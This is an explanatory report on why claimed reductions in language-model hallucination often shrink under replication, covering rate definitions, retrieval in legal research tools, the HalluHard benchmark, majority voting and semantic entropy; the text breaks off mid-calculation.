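# Why claimed fixes for language model hallucination often fail to replicate

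## What counts as a hallucination, a fix and a replication?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or that its given source does not support. Since 2022, researchers and companies have announced many ways to reduce hallucination, usually reporting the improvement as a percentage. When others tried the same methods on newer models, on different questions or with stricter grading, some of the gains remained, but many shrank or vanished. This is partly because papers define hallucination differently, so two papers can each report halving it when they measured different things.

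### Two kinds of error

Factuality is agreement with the world. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a user who asked for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model named Urraca of Castile, but the right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied document. In another of the survey's examples, a user asked the model to summarise a few lines about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the summary called the friend Lucas. A reader could find that mistake only by comparing the summary with the text.

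An answer can be true and still contradict the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a hypothetical model given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where Holmes lives, the model correctly replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which contradicts the passage. An answer can also match the text and be false, as when a model faithfully repeats an error in a document.

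Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data, so a model that repeats a popular falsehood it learned in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would count only confident errors, and treats a wrong answer with an honest "I might be mistaken" as a hypothesis. The definition at the top of this report is broader than the one in *HalluLens* because learned falsehoods also mislead readers. It partly agrees with Yona and colleagues, since it requires the model to present the statement as fact, but graders seldom make that distinction. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) grades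 answers to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, and marks an answer incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the answer is hedged.

### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word, and a procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to choose one. The model learns the probabilities from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels separating true statements from false ones. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model may write a wrong date that reads just as well as the right one.

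Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved a rough lower limit for this kind of error in a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only this first training (a base model) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The limit applies to base models. Chat products use instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, and that training can teach a model to say "I don't know".

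### What a fix does

Papers use "reducing hallucination" to mean detection, prevention or abstention. In the earlier question about Afonso II, a detector would attach a warning or a suspicion score to the false answer, "Urraca of Castile", but leave the answer unchanged. Prevention would make the model answer "Dulce of Barcelona" instead. Abstention would replace the false answer with a refusal or an "I don't know". Only prevention gives the user a correct answer that was missing before, though a detector can easily be turned into an abstention system by withholding answers that score above a threshold.

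The methods also act at different points. Retrieval gives the model documents to read. Repeated sampling compares several of the model's answers to the same question. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, which researchers hope differs when the answer is wrong. Other methods change the decoding step or add a verifier, which is a model or procedure that checks the answer before it reaches the user. Developers can also train the model to recognise its limits.

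A system that abstains when unsure gives fewer wrong answers, but it also withholds some right ones. Kalai and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA with a simple fix in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and right answers from 71% to 61%. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. On most leaderboards it lowers a model's score, because they give no credit for abstaining.

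*Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes measuring the loss directly by running the same model with and without the fix and counting the questions it answered correctly before but refuses afterwards. This matters because a developer can lower the number of wrong answers just by making a model more reluctant to answer. Yona and colleagues complain that claimed reductions often only move the refusal threshold, leaving the model no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

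### Three hallucination rates

A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by some total, and three totals are commonly used. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, and a developer then applies a fix that makes it more cautious.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 150 |
| Skipped questions | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% (300 of 1,000) | 15% (150 of 1,000) |
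| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 33% (300 of 900) | 21% (150 of 700) |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% (300 of 400) | 33% (150 of 450) |

The developer could truthfully announce that the rate fell by half, by about a third, or by more than half. But the model also gives 50 fewer correct answers, and a reader who sees only one of these rates cannot tell.

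The right total to divide by depends on what the rate is meant to show. Dividing by all questions, as *HalluScore* (2026) does, shows how often a system will mislead its users. Dividing by attempted answers, as *HalluLens* does, shows how likely an answer on the screen is to be wrong. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the total. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows what a model does when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses this total and includes partly correct answers in it.

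The three rates can move in different directions. If the model in the table learned the answers to 50 of the questions it skipped before any fix, it would have 650 right, 300 wrong and 50 skipped. It would clearly be a better model, but its rate would stay at 30% over all questions, fall from 33% to 32% over attempts, and rise from 75% to 86% over questions not answered correctly.

Real models show gaps this wide. Bang and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the much larger GPT-4o on questions drawn from Wikipedia. Of the questions each model attempted, the small model got 48% wrong and GPT-4o got 45% wrong. But the small model declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so over all questions the small model gave a wrong answer about 8% of the time and GPT-4o about 43%. GPT-4o also gave six times as many right answers.

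A combined score does not remove the difficulty. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. In the October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of three measures. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best combined score.

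### Three ways to test a claim again

Replication means repeating a published test with the same model version, questions, prompts and grading to see whether the result recurs. A generalisation test applies the published method to new models, questions or domains. Re-scoring grades the same kind of outputs with a different measure of correctness. For example, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) might replace ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference text.

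If a careful replication fails, the original result is in doubt. If a generalisation test fails, the original result may still be sound but hold only in its first setting. If a gain disappears under re-scoring, the original grading method probably produced it. Strict replications of hallucination fixes are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from generalisation tests and re-scoring, so the common verdict that a fix "failed to replicate" is usually too imprecise.

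Other fields define these terms differently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. Replication as used here is closer to what that report calls reproducibility.

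OpenAI's comparison of two of its own small models on SimpleQA comes close to a replicated result. In 2025 OpenAI reported that o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5 mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. When Kalai and colleagues later ran both models, o4-mini got 21% right and 77% wrong, and GPT-5 mini got 16% right and 21% wrong. Both times, the newer model was right slightly less often and wrong far less often, but the individual figures changed, and the newer model's abstentions rose from 52% to 63%. Three of the four researchers on the later paper worked at OpenAI, so this was hardly an outside check, but it gives an idea of how much figures can shift even when the questions stay the same.

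A baseline is the simple alternative that a new method must outperform. For a fix that works by abstaining, the unmodified model is a weak baseline, since almost any rule for skipping questions will remove some errors. A harder and fairer baseline is a crude rule that lowers the error rate to the same level as the new method does. The new method should then keep more of the right answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method was built or tuned on and the data it is later used on. A detector whose threshold suits film trivia may flag far too much or far too little on questions about contract law.

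### How to read a detector's score

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. A detector that scores 0.8 ranks such a pair correctly four times out of five.

Detectors are less useful in practice than their AUROC suggests. Yona and colleagues found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, and they simulated using such a detector on a model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, the system has to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce the error rate to 5%. At 0.85 it still loses about 28%, and the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. These scores are simulated, and two real detectors with the same AUROC can lose different shares of correct answers at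 a given threshold, so the percentages show only the rough size of the loss.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Even when a model is well calibrated, its confidence may not help detect errors. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could even be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated zero confidence in each answer. In practice, models usually err by overstating their confidence. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI models of 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview,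 consistently did this when asked how confident they were.

### The common benchmarks

Four sets of test material recur in this research:

- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, so a model that has absorbed popular falsehoods tends to repeat them.
- HaluEval mixes sound answers with plausible false ones, many of them written by ChatGPT, and tests whether a model can recognise the false ones.
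- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers, and by 2024 Wei and colleagues already considered it too easy for leading models.
- RAGTruth collects answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported passages marked by human annotators.

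## Does giving a model documents to read stop it making things up?

Giving a model documents to read usually reduces hallucination but does not end it. The technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a model look things up instead of relying on what it learned in training. It comes close to a full solution on short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with extended reasoning and web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's items probably contain errors, so there is little room left to improve. Without search, GPT-5 got only 49% right in tests by Kalai and colleagues. But lawyers, doctors and researchers often ask questions that need several documents, or documents that take skill to interpret, and retrieval leaves many more errors on those questions.

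### How retrieval works and where it fails

A typical system works in five steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query. Many systems convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It searches a collection of documents for those that best match the query.
3. It filters the results and picks out the most relevant passages.
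4. It inserts those passages into the prompt, next to the user's question.
5. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages, usually with citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, gives the example of a user who asks for the year of the *Brown v. Board of Education* decision. The system looks up the case in a legal database and passes the record to the model, which only has to copy the date. A model working from memory might get the year right for a famous case, but it could easily write a plausible wrong year for an obscure one.

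An error at any step can reach the answer. The search may return the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the embeddings matched because the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. A document can also match the topic and still not apply. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, the same tool cited a case about deadlines in tax court.

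Sometimes the system finds the right document but the model misstates its contents. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, wrongly stated that the "undue burden" test still governs abortion cases. The three articles it cited all discuss the Supreme Court's reversal of that law, and one mentions the reversal in its title. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, stated that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

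A model can cite a real source that does not support its claim. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that overturned it. *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that such errors may be worse than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it and not finding it, but she has to read and understand a real case to see that it does not support the claim.

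### What the legal research companies claimed

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers presented retrieval as the answer. LexisNexis (2023) launched Lexis+ AI that October, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The start-up Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". In 2023 Thomson Reuters said of hallucinations, "We avoid [them] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", and its *Breaking New Ground Utilizing AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Edge Canada with CoCounsel* makes nearly the same claim for the Canadian version. Magesh and colleagues, who collected many of these statements, also found vendors describing retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations.

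Thomson Reuters made inconsistent claims about hallucinations. When the Westlaw tool launched, the ABA Journal reported product head Mike Dahn as saying that its makers had worked to "dramatically reduce hallucinations", a much weaker claim than eliminating them. The tool's homepage also carried a warning about occasional inaccuracies. But Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Reaction to AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw Precision* reproduces a journalist's paraphrase of Dahn, in which solving hallucinations is "a pretty low bar to clear". In February 2024, a company executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

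The companies also used "hallucination" to mean different things. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases and statutes, while another included any plausible but completely false response. LexisNexis's chief product officer explained in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that a link means the user can open the cited document, and that the company could not validate citations without links. The LexisNexis promise was therefore narrower than it appeared. It meant that linked documents exist, not that they support the sentences citing them. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep this promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question. They also mention a report that in early 2024 Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which would break even this narrow promise.

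### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions on which federal appeals courts disagree. Another 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

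Between March and May 2024, the researchers pasted the questions by hand into the three commercial tools. They also gave the questions to GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. The comparison is not perfectly fair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages a model from abstaining. But Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes fairly close to testing one model with and without retrieval.

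People with legal training graded every answer. They first marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal, and a single false statement made it incorrect. For correct answers, they then checked the citations. An answer was grounded if valid sources supported its key claims, ungrounded if it cited nothing for them, and misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support them. The researchers counted incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals or ungrounded answers as incomplete. Only correct, grounded answers counted as accurate. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, marked 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85% of them.

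The table uses the counts in the journal version. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
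| GPT-4 without documents | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4, but none came close to avoiding hallucination. People usually quote these two results, but the table also shows that the tools improved in different ways. Lexis+ AI gave more accurate answers than GPT-4 and far fewer wrong ones. Ask Practical Law AI got its low rate by leaving most questions without a complete answer, since it searches only a library of practice articles, not case law. Westlaw's tool was accurate on fewer questions than GPT-4. When Magesh and colleagues looked only at direct answers, neither of these two Thomson Reuters products was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

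Westlaw's poor result may be partly due to the grading, which counted a whole answer as wrong if it contained one false statement. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include one. The 33% is therefore the share of Westlaw's answers that contained a false statement, not the share of its statements that were false. Longer answers are still a drawback for users, who have more to check.

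Retrieval may help most on questions the model answers poorly from memory, and may add errors on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On ten questions about who wrote an obscure opinion, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine and the Lexis and Westlaw tools on none, although the tools mostly gave incomplete answers. On 11 questions about recent changes in the law, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine, Westlaw's tool on six and Lexis+ AI on three. But on 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use, GPT-4 hallucinated on one and Westlaw's tool on nine. These groups of questions are too small for firm conclusions.

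The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw's tool the figures were 20% and 61%, and its search results often looked relevant. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool.

### How the vendors replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The company objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that comparing that product with Lexis+ AI was unfair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

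Dahn, responding for Thomson Reuters, said the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each result and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn also said the Stanford study included types of question that the company rarely or never saw. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the study's 42%.

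Both figures could be right, because they come from different sets of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Their study therefore tests generalisation, while Thomson Reuters was defending its result in the original setting. But the company did not publish its test data, so outsiders could not attempt a replication. Even if the company's figure is right, a tool that is inaccurate one time in ten does not fit its maker's claim to avoid hallucinations.

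LexisNexis also said that unpublished data suggested a much lower rate than the study's. It said a version released in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI, fixed many of the problems. It still used the study in its marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised an accuracy rate more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI.

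Both companies have since replaced or rebuilt these tools, so the 2024 rates do not describe the products a lawyer would buy today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises caution for this reason. It also describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief does not show how often the current product fails, but a promise of real citations does not cover this kind of error.

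### HalluHard and the effect of web search

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests retrieval on newer models and in more fields. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the Stanford test. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

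A judge model then extracts individual claims from the answers, searches the web, and opens the cited sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference does not exist, its details are wrong, or the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so the cited paper, though real, does not support the claim. For programming, the judge instead looks for packages or functions that do not exist, and a single one fails the whole answer.

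To save money, Fan and colleagues judged only 100 conversations in each of the first three fields, with up to five claims per answer, and all 200 in programming. They also compared the judge with two postgraduate students who labelled more than 120 claims by hand. The judge matched the students' consensus on whether the reference was sound for 97% of claims, but on whether the source supported the claim for only 88%. With that much disagreement about support, differences of a few points between models mean little.

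Web search halved the average hallucination rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking by more than a quarter. The effect varied a great deal by field:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
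| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models most in research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking with law or Claude Opus 4.5 with programming, and the small rises there may be due to chance.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of search a little, because models without search still had to give citations. They had to recall sources' titles and contents from memory, which few users would ask of them. The rates also don't measure how many statements were false. A true claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it, so the 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search includes some true claims with bad citations.

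Fan and colleagues also measured bad references and unsupported claims separately on the research questions. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference by about four fifths in both models, from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking usually cited a real paper, but about half the time the paper did not support the claim.

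One cause is that the models could not open PDFs from the links their search returned. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models may have cited papers without reading the relevant pages. GPT-5.2 Thinking cited research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopaedia-like pages. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains the gap between the two models. If so, part of Claude's lead comes from using sources that are easier to read, and a researcher who wants the original papers might not benefit from it.

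Mistakes also carry over from one turn to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Hallucination rates tended to rise during the conversation in the fields that required citations, but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

The evidence on search comes from only these two models. Fan and colleagues left out Google's Gemini with search because their judge could not open its links, and the open-weight models they tested had no built-in search. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the percentages will be more out of date than the difference between finding a source and representing it correctly.

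### When the documents do not contain the answer

A search can return documents on the right subject that still do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of documents sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a document that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because he might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

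The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by this definition, after finding that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several 2024 models on three sets of questions. Insufficient documents were common even in standard benchmarks. In Musique, whose questions require a model to combine two to four facts, 55% of the questions came with documents that did not contain enough information to answer them.

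The models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o from 34% to 31%. Much of this drop is intended, since a model should answer when it has found the answer. But the models also often answered wrongly when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any material on the subject may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer. Even when the documents were sufficient, models that failed to answer correctly usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

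Making the system abstain whenever its documents are insufficient would prevent some made-up answers, but it would also block many correct ones. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the answer came from training, sometimes the documents filled a gap in what the model had learned, and sometimes the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency of the documents and the model's self-reported confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. They compared this with using confidence alone, which is a fair baseline because both systems can abstain equally often. The share of answered questions that were correct rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, a smaller Google model. But adding the sufficiency signal made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where it got only 18% of questions right.

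Sufficient documents can also be wrong, since the definition requires only a plausible answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this with small models that have had no extra training for the task. Each question comes in four versions, with at most five passages per version. In the first, the passages support the answer. In the second, they are degraded but usually still good enough. In the third, the needed evidence is missing. In the fourth, the researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the others, but instructions to abstain failed when the passage was misleading.

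This is a hard test because the altered passage looks like good evidence. A model has little chance of detecting the change unless it compares the passage with what it learned in training. Two of the five methods in the study attempt this by running the same question again without the documents. That can help only when the model learned enough in training to contradict the passage, and people add retrieval mainly for questions that the model can't answer reliably without it.

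## Can asking the same question several times expose a false answer?

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a false answer if the model is guessing, because its guesses tend to differ. It does not expose a mistake the model makes every time. Researchers call the technique repeated sampling. Unlike retrieval, it needs no documents, but each extra answer takes about as much computing as the first.

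The answers differ because decoding usually involves chance. If a model gives one next word a probability of 60% and another 40%, the system picks between them at random in those proportions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

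A system can show the user the most common answer, which may replace a wrong answer with a right one. Or it can measure how much the answers disagree and treat greater disagreement as a stronger sign that an answer is false.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the voting method, which they called self-consistency. It has four steps:

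1. The prompt includes a few worked examples, so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The model solves the problem many times (40 in the main tests).
3. The system reads the final answer from each solution and ignores the reasoning.
4. It returns the answer that appears most often.

In symbols, if the final answers are a₁ to aₘ, the system returns the answer a with the largest Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave that answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the many valid ways to solve a problem all lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

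The table shows accuracy for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, and UL2-20B, which is less than a twentieth of its size.

| | PaLM-540B, one answer | PaLM-540B, vote | UL2-20B, one answer | UL2-20B, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 56.5% | 74.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| AQuA (algebra questions) | 35.8% | 48.3% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| StrategyQA (questions that combine several facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
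| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.0% | 80.7% | 51.4% | 55.7% |

Voting helped most in mathematics, and the larger model gained more on three of the four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that solution. On GSM8K this made almost no difference (74.1% against 74.4% for unweighted votes), because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

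A vote helps only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives many different wrong answers the other 60%. A vote over 40 samples will nearly always pick the right answer. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, the vote will usually pick that one, and accuracy on the question will fall from 40% to about 10%.

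The system must also identify which answers match. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options but hard for free text, so Wang and colleagues limited the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set.

### Do the gains carry over to other models and tasks?

Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, studied methods that prompt an unchanged model several times and combine the results. They first surveyed earlier tests of such methods and found that these used a great variety of benchmarks and models, which makes published gains hard to compare. If one method gains ten points on a maths benchmark and another gains five on a trivia benchmark with a different model, nobody can tell which method is better.

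They then ran six methods themselves across a range of benchmarks and models:

- Chain of Thought has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.
- Self-Consistency takes a vote over many such answers.
- ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, such as looking something up.
- Tree of Thoughts explores several lines of reasoning and drops the unpromising ones.
- Graph of Thoughts can also merge partial results from different lines.
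- Multi-Agent Debate has several copies of a model answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, which makes it a relative of critique and revision.

*TMLR*, a summary by the UVA Security Research Group at the University of Virginia, charts how much each of six methods raised or lowered accuracy compared with the model alone. Every method lowered performance on at least one benchmark. GSM8K and Document Merging, in which a model combines several documents into one, were the only benchmarks where all six methods helped on average. The best-known result for self-consistency, PaLM-540B's gain of 17.9 points, was on GSM8K, so it is a poor guide to how voting performs on other benchmarks.

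Jerge and Evans also found that methods that greatly improved weaker models often failed to improve better ones. Larger models usually gained more in the 2022 results, but PaLM-540B got only 56.5% of GSM8K right before voting, so it could still gain up to 43.5 points. A model that already gets 95% right can gain at most five points, and it may make its remaining mistakes every time.

These tests measure generalisation, so they do not cast doubt on the original figures. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (Vaugrante et al., 2025) is closer to a replication, though of a different kind of method. Vaugrante and colleagues retested prompting techniques on reasoning questions they had checked by hand, and found no statistically significant differences for nearly all of the techniques.

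*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) suggests several reasons for such failures. Some benchmark questions had spelling mistakes or no question mark, models changed over time, and researchers sometimes misclassified outputs. Some studies were also small or uneven. The study that introduced EmotionPrompting, which adds emotional appeals to a prompt, used only 45 tasks. The study of Re-Reading, which repeats the question, tested GPT models on three types of reasoning benchmark but Llama 2 models on only one.

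Most of the benchmarks in this work measure reasoning, not factual recall, so they are indirect evidence about hallucination. Taking the most common of several answers can correct a calculation error, since the model may get the calculation right on other attempts, but it can't recover a birthday the model never learned. The model may well guess a different date each time, though, and a detector can use that inconsistency as a sign that the answer may be false.

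### Detecting disagreement

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence of a passage with other passages the model wrote in response to the same prompt. If the first passage gives a chemist's birthplace as Leeds and the others name four different towns, the sentence is suspect. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to make the comparison, from counting shared sequences of words to asking a language model.

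*SelfCheckGPT* outperformed several other detectors, including some that use the model's word probabilities. However, it was tested on only 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about individual people, and its most accurate version, which uses a language model to do the checking, needed a lot of computing. The paper acknowledges both limits.

That version did much worse in a later test on short questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.685 on TriviaQA with one small model. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 0.548, little better than guessing. This again tests generalisation, since the original task was to check long passages. Li and colleagues also ran it only as a baseline for their own method, so they may not have achieved its best performance.

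Detectors that compare wording can mistake a change of phrasing for a change of answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to count only differences in meaning:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. The system groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. In the main tests, GPT-3.5 made these judgements.
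3. The system calculates p, each group's share of the answers, and then the entropy over all the groups, H = −Σ p log p.

The standard version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers. The simpler version described here only counts the answers, so it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada and answers Toronto five times, Montreal three times and Vancouver twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms:

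H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

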